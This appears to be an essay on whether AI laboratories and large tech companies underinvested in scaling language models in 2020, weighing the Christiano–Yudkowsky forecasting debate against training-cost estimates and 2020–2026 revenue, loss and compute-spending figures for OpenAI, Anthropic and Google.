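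Christiano argued that if somebody can raise a sum X to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise half of X six months earlier, because the slightly weaker AI would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to each earlier six-month period. If the final system costs $1 billion, somebody should have spent about $250 million a year earlier and $63 million two years earlier, so spending climbs steadily and nobody is taken by surprise.

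Yudkowsky answered that a weaker system may well exist without being the "exciting result which led to a boardroom decision" to spend $100 million. He said that nobody had built a company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. He called Christiano's picture "anti-Thielian", after the investor Peter Thiel, who thinks that innovators must believe in secrets, meaning truths that people could discover but few yet know. On Christiano's argument, nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before someone else had spent $100 million on it. That would hold only if many powerful organisations knew which approach was right and how profitable it would be, and could act on that knowledge. Yudkowsky thought this described an imaginary world of sensible people. He argued that in the real world, important inventions such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane often came from places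 where few people were investing.

Christiano said that it is easier to improve things on which people have not yet spent much, and he did not claim that firms had already made every good investment. In his view, AlphaGo improved so quickly because a large laboratory had taken over a problem that individual programmers used to work on. He expected such jumps to become rarer as investment grew and researchers used up the easy improvements. He put spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions.

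When Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed the conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, she used the history of flight to explain the distinction. Christiano, she said, would expect smooth progress in the cost of air travel per mile, which many companies were trying hard to reduce, but not in how high a machine could fly in 1903, when hardly anyone was trying.

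Language models in 2020 were somewhere in between. Several rich laboratories were working on them but spending only a tiny share of their budgets on them. Christiano's theory therefore allows for a large neglected opportunity in 2020. He mainly predicts that it would not stay neglected once a lot of money was at stake. In a comment under the first conversation, he listed "ML labs failing to make investments in scaling" among the things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky, though he thought the evidence on the other side was stronger.

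*Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* discusses how much human folly a forecast should allow for. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose views had influenced Cotra's, thought that past economic growth already included "a normal rate of insanity and screwups". He counted among the screwups the failure to scale neural networks rapidly over the past decade until money became the limit. Cotra asked Yudkowsky whether extending a trend doesn't already allow for the world's mistakes, since people were making mistakes while the trend was forming. She also described Christiano's method as assuming that markets for AI were less efficient at the time than they would be later.

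Christiano, Cotra and Shulman all expected fairly smooth progress, yet they thought that companies had been slow to scale or at least that the market had been inefficient. So someone can believe that companies underinvested in 2020 without sharing Yudkowsky's view of the world. The three may still have been wrong, since none of them had seen the companies' internal forecasts.

### What they said about GPT-3

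Yudkowsky was the most willing of the four to believe that companies miss large opportunities, but he did not think a bigger GPT-3 was the big one they had missed. Discussing what GPT-3 lacked with Christiano and Cotra, he thought that simply enlarging it would not supply the missing "deep core" of general intelligence, which he expected to require at least one major design change. Christiano thought that adding layers, perhaps with a different training objective, would probably be enough.

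Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano thought GPT-3 was worth much commercially. Yudkowsky said it had very few applications because it was not quite right and not quite complete. He compared it to a car that handles 99% of situations on the road and so is "economically almost worthless". Christiano thought GPT-3 had little value mainly because it was "still really dumb", and less because of the rare cases it could not cover. He also found the improvement over GPT-2 less surprising given that OpenAI had spent about a hundred times more.

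These remarks are useful evidence for rational doubt. Both men had thought about powerful AI for years and took it very seriously, and neither had a search advertising business to protect. More than a year after GPT-3 appeared, they still saw little money in it, so an executive who reached the same conclusion in 2020 was not unusually blind.

Cotra pressed Yudkowsky on what GPT-3 implied for his general outlook. Each GPT model had been much better than the last, with hardly any change in design. She said that Christiano and Dario Amodei had predicted this, and that the scaling laws had been used to forecast GPT-3's performance before it was built. Yudkowsky accepted that GPT-3 was "noticeable evidence" for their view, since they had predicted its success more narrowly than he had. But he warned that people who bet on a trend win a little each time it continues and lose much more when it stops.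 The scaling laws had held over a range of 100 million to a billion, so Shulman was confident about the next hundredfold increase or so, but not about a further ten-billionfold increase.

In the same exchange, Shulman and Yudkowsky came close to making a checkable forecast. Yudkowsky took GPT-3's training cost to be $12 million, more than twice Li's estimate. He understood Christiano's view to imply that somebody should be willing to spend $120 million on GPT-4 by May 2022, because GPT-3 had by then earned some revenue and led to products such as Codex, a program that writes code. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at a cost of more than $100 million.

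The forecast looks even better when it includes the other laboratories. These are some of the largest runs from the period, with costs at Li's price for GPT-3 except for GPT-4, where the figure is Altman's:

| Model | Date | Training cost | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Published May 2020 | $5 million | |
| Gopher | Trained by December 2020 | $9 million | 1.8 times |
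| Megatron-Turing NLG | Published 2021 | $13 million | 1.4 times |
| PaLM | Published April 2022 | $37 million | 2.8 times |
| GPT-4 | Trained by August 2022 | Over $100 million | At least 2.7 times |

If the cost had doubled every six months, as in Christiano's argument, it would have grown about 23-fold in the 27 months between the first row and the last. It actually grew at least 20-fold. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and Altman's figure may include costs that the others leave out. Still, OpenAI's apparent leap from $5 million to $100 million was a series of smaller steps if you include its rivals' models.

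Christiano's argument suggests that investment should follow visible profits, but most of this money did not. DeepMind and Google were not selling access to Gopher or PaLM at the time, and OpenAI's revenue was still small. The laboratories were responding to one another's results and to hopes of later profit. This does not refute Christiano, who did say he expected investors to spend largely in the hope of future profit. But if investment follows such hopes, it can depend more on what a few people happen to believe than his original argument allowed.

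### Do investors react in time?

Yudkowsky thought even financial markets react late. During his discussion with Christiano, share prices were falling over the debts of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer he had been reading about for weeks. He asked why AI, "which isn't even an asset market", should be any quicker if thousands of professional traders could be slow to respond to public news. Christiano pointed out that the market had dropped only 1.5% since the previous Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over two weeks. Yudkowsky conceded that a 2% move was close to noise and said he had meant the wider swings around it.

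Evergrande is a weak example because a small fall spread over several weeks could easily have been a sensible response to gradually worsening news. Yudkowsky's remark about asset markets is much stronger and does not depend on the example. Traders could sell Evergrande's shares within seconds of changing their minds, but nobody could do anything comparable about Google's training budget.

Translation is a better test of whether companies pursue an opportunity that everyone can see. Yudkowsky told Shulman that GPT-2 had made him expect translation programs that finally worked well, but that none had arrived, even though they would clearly make money. Shulman put the existing translation industry at tens of billions of dollars a year and thought much better translation could create hundreds of billions in value. One reader replied that DeepL, a small company, had beaten Google Translate with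 far less computing power and data, but readers who looked for independent comparisons found mixed results. Another reader suggested that Google had little incentive to improve a translator that it mostly gave away. If so, Google could know about an obvious improvement and still leave it unused, because its users would get most of the benefit.

The participants also tried to agree on future events that would show who was right. Yudkowsky said that spending more than $50 billion on a single AI project would start to look like Christiano's world, and that $10 trillion would look much more like it. Companies now spend well over $50 billion a year on AI computing in total, but that is spread across many projects, so it can't be compared directly with his lower threshold.

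He also imagined investors responding to an impressive feat instead of revenue. An AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the proof might persuade Jeff Bezos to invest $50 billion in the AI's successor. Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky suggested that this order of events would favour his own view.

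In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The world economy was still growing far more slowly than 7%, so the proof came first. But Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts had not been far apart. Yudkowsky gave the proof a 40% chance of coming before the end of the world if that was less than five years away, and 65% if it was further off. Compared with Christiano's one in three, the outcome favours Yudkowsky by two to one at most. The proof also does not support his story about Bezos, because investors were already spending enormous sums on AI before it existed.

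### Who knew what in 2020?

Gwern described OpenAI in 2020 as betting that it knew "an important truth which is a secret", namely that the scaling hypothesis was true. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint that companies ignored a known opportunity, because most companies cannot have known about scaling if it was a secret.

Gwern could answer that the opportunity was a secret in Thiel's sense, meaning that the evidence was public but most people rejected the conclusion. This describes 2020 fairly well, since OpenAI had published its scaling laws in January and any laboratory could have checked them. It also makes the disbelief explanation more precise, because other companies had the information but lacked confidence in an interpretation of it.

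But the interpretation was still a forecast, and even Gwern was surprised that the curves held as far as GPT-3. People who call the scaling hypothesis a truth that others missed are treating a bet as if its outcome had been known in advance.

Companies had even less evidence about demand. Nobody at OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be, and a company cannot be blamed for ignoring customers that nobody had found. The "large, known opportunity" was therefore only partly known in the summer of 2020. Scaling would predictably reduce a model's prediction error, but the claim that it would also make the model more capable was plausible but disputed, and any estimate of revenue was a guess.

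The most confident people had the least power to act. OpenAI's leaders could train a model but could not raise a billion dollars for a single run. At Google, Shazeer was very ambitious and had access to many chips, but he lacked the authority to take half of them. Google's executives had that authority but could not reliably tell whether he was right.

Outsiders who believed in scaling could at least buy shares. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he had bet on AI companies and done well, although he would have done better if he hadn't moved money from Nvidia into other chip companies, which rose by 50% while Nvidia rose by 70%. Shulman noted that Nvidia's price had risen more than fiftyfold since 2014. Investors had clearly noticed that AI would need a lot of chips.

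However, buying Nvidia's shares from another investor does not train a model. Buying Google's shares would hardly have helped either. In the earlier example, a reliable $50 million trial was worth $650 million to the company that ran it. Google's parent company was worth about $1 trillion in mid-2020, so a shareholder certain that Google would run the trial could expect a gain of less than 0.07%. Nobody could have bought enough shares to force the decision, because Google's two founders controlled a majority of the votes.

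The remaining way to act was to start a company. Anthropic's founders did this in 2021, but their first funding round was far too small for a billion-dollar training run. Competition could correct a mistake by Google or Microsoft, but it would take years, while a share trader can act in seconds.

This delay limits what we can conclude from the absence of a billion-dollar training run. Nobody had shown that such a run would be profitable, and most of those who expected it to be could not fund one. The argument that somebody would have taken a good opportunity works better for smaller runs, which several laboratories could afford and could justify without being certain of the return. DeepMind took such an opportunity and was training Gopher within months of GPT-3.

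A public test of a chatbot was also cheap, but Google refused to run one with Meena. No comparable chatbot caught on with the public until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

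## Do later revenues show that the 2020 budgets were too low?

OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026). These revenues overstate what a company lost by refusing to pay for a larger model in 2020. Revenue is not profit, and the companies that held back entered later, so their loss is the difference between starting in 2020 and starting when they did.

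### Costs and revenues, 2020 to 2026

The most careful estimates of training costs come from the research group Epoch AI. Its paper *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) treats chips as equipment that loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips arrive. A three-month run on $100 million worth of chips therefore costs about $8 million, plus electricity. By this method, the final training run for GPT-4 cost $40 million. Including experiments and failed attempts, hardware costs rose 22-fold, from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. Altman's figure of more than $100 million for GPT-4 probably includes some of those experiments and failed attempts, and perhaps salaries.

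Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to put the cost of the most expensive run for 2026 at roughly ten times that of GPT-4's. OpenAI's revenue for 2024 and 2025 comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. The combined figures come from You and Bye and are annualised, which means they scale recent revenue up to a full year.

| Year | Largest training runs | Revenue |
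|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3: $4 million with experiments | OpenAI starts selling access to GPT-3 |
| 2022 | PaLM: $37 million at Li's price; GPT-4: $40 million, or $90 million with experiments | OpenAI: $28 million |
| 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra: $30 million | Both companies: $2.1 billion annualised by the end of the year |
| 2024 | OpenAI's final runs: about $500 million in total | OpenAI: $3.7 billion. Both: $6.5 billion annualised by the end of the year |
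| 2025 | No separate estimate | OpenAI: $13 billion. Both: $30 billion annualised by the end of the year |
| 2026 | Most expensive run by July: about $400 million | Both: $105 billion annualised by August |

The combined revenue figures are somewhat high because, when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

### Spending on models moved first

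The cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 every year since 2016, when nobody was selling large language models. GPT-4 finished training three months before ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI's total revenue that year was less than a third of the model's hardware bill. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chips used to train it cost $800 million to buy, nearly 30 times that year's revenue, although their owner could later use them for other work. Google had trained PaLM by April 2022 and was not selling access to it.

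ChatGPT's success did not make the cost of single training runs grow any faster. The cost rose tenfold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026, doubling every year, whereas at the earlier rate it would have risen about 18-fold. Poleg warns that the database covers only some models, so it may miss more expensive runs that companies kept quiet about. Dario Amodei said in 2024 that somebody would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. But the available estimates don't clearly show that anyone had paid for the billion-dollar run Jones thought plausible in 2020, even by 2026, unless you count the full purchase price of the chips.

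Total spending on AI compute has grown quickly, but final training runs account for little of it. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has since grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, not counting the compute for serving customers, and that only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs for models it released.

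Companies paid for runs of up to $40 million before they had customers, and began spending billions once ChatGPT had attracted some. The timing of the early runs fits both explanations. DeepMind and Google scaled up after seeing GPT-3's results, without waiting for revenue, which suggests that disbelief had held them back. But a company with rational doubts should also have been willing to spend $9 million or $40 million on a trial. The later surge is more informative, and it favors rational doubt, because companies spent the sums that a doubter would have refused mostly after they knew that people wanted the product.

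Two facts weaken that inference. Microsoft was already preparing its $10 billion investment in April 2022, so some of the money behind the surge was planned before ChatGPT's release. And GPT-4, which was much more capable than GPT-3, came out less than four months after ChatGPT. Executives who had doubted the technology and those who had doubted the market therefore both had reason to change their minds in the same few months, and we can't tell from chip sales which of them did.

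### What one success proves

Later success is some evidence that an earlier refusal to invest was a mistake, but it is easy to give it too much weight. Suppose a careful executive in 2020 should have given large language models either a 10% or a 50% chance of commercial success, and you initially think 10% is four times as likely to be the right estimate. If success would be worth $8 billion, a 10% chance justifies refusing a $1 billion training run and a 50% chance does not. Success is five times as likely if 50% was right, so after seeing it you should favour 50% at odds of five to four. That is a large change, but it still leaves a 44% chance that the executive's caution was correct.

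Even this overstates the case, because people write about the neglected technologies that succeeded and forget the ones that stayed worthless.

The revenue growth has surprised even specialists who had several years of sales figures. You and Bye think it was natural to expect growth to slow as the companies got bigger, and they call the acceleration in 2026 "simply astonishing". An executive in the summer of 2020 had no revenue to extrapolate from, so it seems harsh to blame that person for not predicting this growth.

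The outcome is better evidence of how large the profits could be than of how likely they were. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors expected it to be valued at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). To an investor in 2020 who required a return of 30% a year, $2 trillion six years later would have been worth about $410 billion. A $1 billion training run would then have been a good bet even with a 0.25% chance of leading to such a company. Jones's case always depended on a small chance of an enormous profit, and such profits no longer seem far-fetched.

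But Anthropic did not exist in 2020, and it started in 2021 with only $124 million. Its valuation is evidence that the opportunity was enormous, and also that a company could take a large part of it without spending anything in 2020.

### What scale could not have bought in 2020

GPT-3 was a niche product that earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. You and Bye attribute the first surge in revenue to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which took OpenAI to $1 billion a year in 2023. They suggest that a second surge came from coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks by themselves and became good enough around the end of 2025. Combined revenue has since risen from $30 billion to $105 billion, so about 70% of it has been added since the start of 2026. Much of that increase may come from a kind of product that nobody was close to building in 2020.

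OpenAI trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers so that it would follow instructions. Brown and colleagues had only proposed this approach when they described GPT-3. A company that bought a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-3's in 2020 would have owned a much better program for continuing text. That program would have been trained on far too little data for its size, as DeepMind later showed with Chinchilla, and the company would still have had to work out how to turn it into an assistant.

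Perhaps it would have done so sooner with a better model to experiment on. If a product needs both scale and a training method, nobody can say how much of the revenue comes from each. But scale alone was worth much less in 2020 than one would infer from 2026 revenue, and some of the work needed people more than chips. GPT-3 had 25 listed contributors and GPT-4 had 284. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff pay, including equity, made up between 29% and 49% of the cost of developing the four models they studied in detail.

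### Would an early leader have stayed ahead?

Epoch AI's breakdown of research spending suggests that the leader pays for most of the mistakes. If nine-tenths of the compute goes on finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer from the leader may get a similar model for a fraction of the price. In 2026 the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the best private ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). To recover the cost of a $1 billion run in four months, a company has to earn at a rate of $3 billion a year after running costs. With an 18-month lead, it would need about $670 million a year.

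Copying is probably easier now than it was in 2020, when fewer people knew how to train large models, so OpenAI's history is a better guide to what an early lead was worth. It was first with GPT-3 and with a popular chatbot, but Anthropic overtook it in quarterly revenue in the spring of 2026. In the third quarter Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, though part of the gap comes from differences in how they count cloud sales. OpenAI's lead won it a very large business, with about $50 billion in annualised revenue by September, but not control of the market.

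### What the delay cost Google

Google's case is the closest thing to a test of how much a slow start hurts a company that already has the chips and the staff. Google announced Gemini Ultra by the end of 2023, about nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The final training run cost an estimated $30 million, against $40 million for GPT-4, partly because Google makes its own chips for less than its rivals pay for Nvidia's. In training, at least, Google mostly caught up in less than a year without paying extra.

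The lost sales were also modest for a company of Google's size. Even if an earlier start had brought Google all of OpenAI's revenue from 2024 and 2025, that would have been about $17 billion, less than a tenth of its parent company's revenue in 2020. OpenAI also lost $21 billion in 2025, so up to the end of that year Google's delay probably cost it very little profit, and may even have saved it money. By the time Brin admitted that Google had underinvested, its parent was worth about four times as much as in mid-2020.

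Another cost was the $2.7 billion Google later spent to bring Shazeer back, about 180 times what Jones thought GPT-3 had cost. The rise in Google's share price also doesn't show what the company would have been worth if it had moved first. Most of the revenue at stake appeared only in 2026, and if OpenAI and Anthropic keep it and make it profitable, the delay will have been expensive. Google could have had some of their customers, but we can only guess how many, because an early Google chatbot would have made the same errors that worried its executives.

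### Who has kept the money?

Revenue is weak evidence that an investment was worth making if the company spends it all. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, though the loss had shrunk relative to sales. Anthropic did much better, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Excluding share-based pay and a charitable programme, its third-quarter margin was 15%. Together, the two companies had an adjusted loss of about $8 billion on revenue of $27 billion that quarter.

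Some of the larger losses reported in the news are misleading. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, attributes most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter of 2026 to computing costs. Nolan says most of it came from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares, and the much smaller operating loss supports this account.

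Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, almost 60% of its revenue. Its suppliers include Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three companies whose 2020 budgets Jones criticised. Tully puts Anthropic's seven main infrastructure contracts at $630 billion, about 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. A cloud company that trained no remarkable models in 2020 can therefore still profit from the AI boom by renting out computers, which makes its earlier caution look less costly.

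The cloud companies in turn pass much of the money on to suppliers, since chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate from June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. These companies are investing more than their gains in the hope of larger ones. Customers have also benefited from lower prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, and OpenAI cut its prices aggressively.

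People who worried in 2020 that a model's owner would keep little of its value were partly right. Competition has pushed prices down, and suppliers of scarce chips have taken a large share of the value. But Anthropic's margin is evidence against the most pessimistic version of that worry, in which rivals undercut one another until nobody recovers the cost of training.

### The 2026 dispute about returns

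Investors still disagree about whether AI spending will pay off. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) describes growing nervousness about the sums. Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud and internet companies will make $770 billion of capital investments in 2026, four times the rate when GPT-4 came out. You and Bye cite an estimate that all generative AI brings in close to $200 billion a year. If the equipment lasts five years, the 2026 investment will cost $154 billion a year, before electricity and staff. Today's revenue could roughly cover that, but not the combined cost of several years of investment at this rate. However, some of the investment serves other businesses, and companies are building for customers they expect later.

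Critics focus on the mismatch between fixed costs and uncertain sales. Rubio-Licht points out that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, while its customers mostly pay for what they use and many could leave at short notice. About $448 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year, which is one and a half times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, adds that in October OpenAI reported annualised revenue $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier, which encouraged talk of a bubble.

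Defenders reply that the demand is real and still growing quickly. If Anthropic's revenue kept rising by 47% a quarter, it would pass $105 billion a year within two quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and says it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. A few days later, Anthropic disclosed its third-quarter operating loss, but his point about its reserves is still valid. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the November share sale raised another $81.3 billion. You and Bye think that if the two companies' revenue passes $300 billion in the next year, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models then stop improving.

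OpenAI provides the critics' best evidence and Anthropic the defenders', although the two companies sell similar products. Their different results suggest that returns depend heavily on how a company runs its business and which customers it attracts, as well as on model quality, and executives could not have learned this from scaling laws in 2020.

If well-informed people can still disagree about the returns after $105 billion of revenue, the returns cannot have been obvious before there was any. But the present dispute is about investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million trial in 2020 could have been a bargain even if many of these investments fail.

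Current budgets are also a poor standard for judging those of 2020. Wildeford observes in *AI is probably not a bubble* that many people who warn of a bubble are also announcing enormous new investments. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg calls a collapse "definitely a possibility" but thinks investing too little would be worse. In 2020, executives at Google risked more blame for an embarrassing chatbot than for a missed opportunity. Now missing out may be the greater risk to an executive's reputation, which could push budgets above what expected profits justify.
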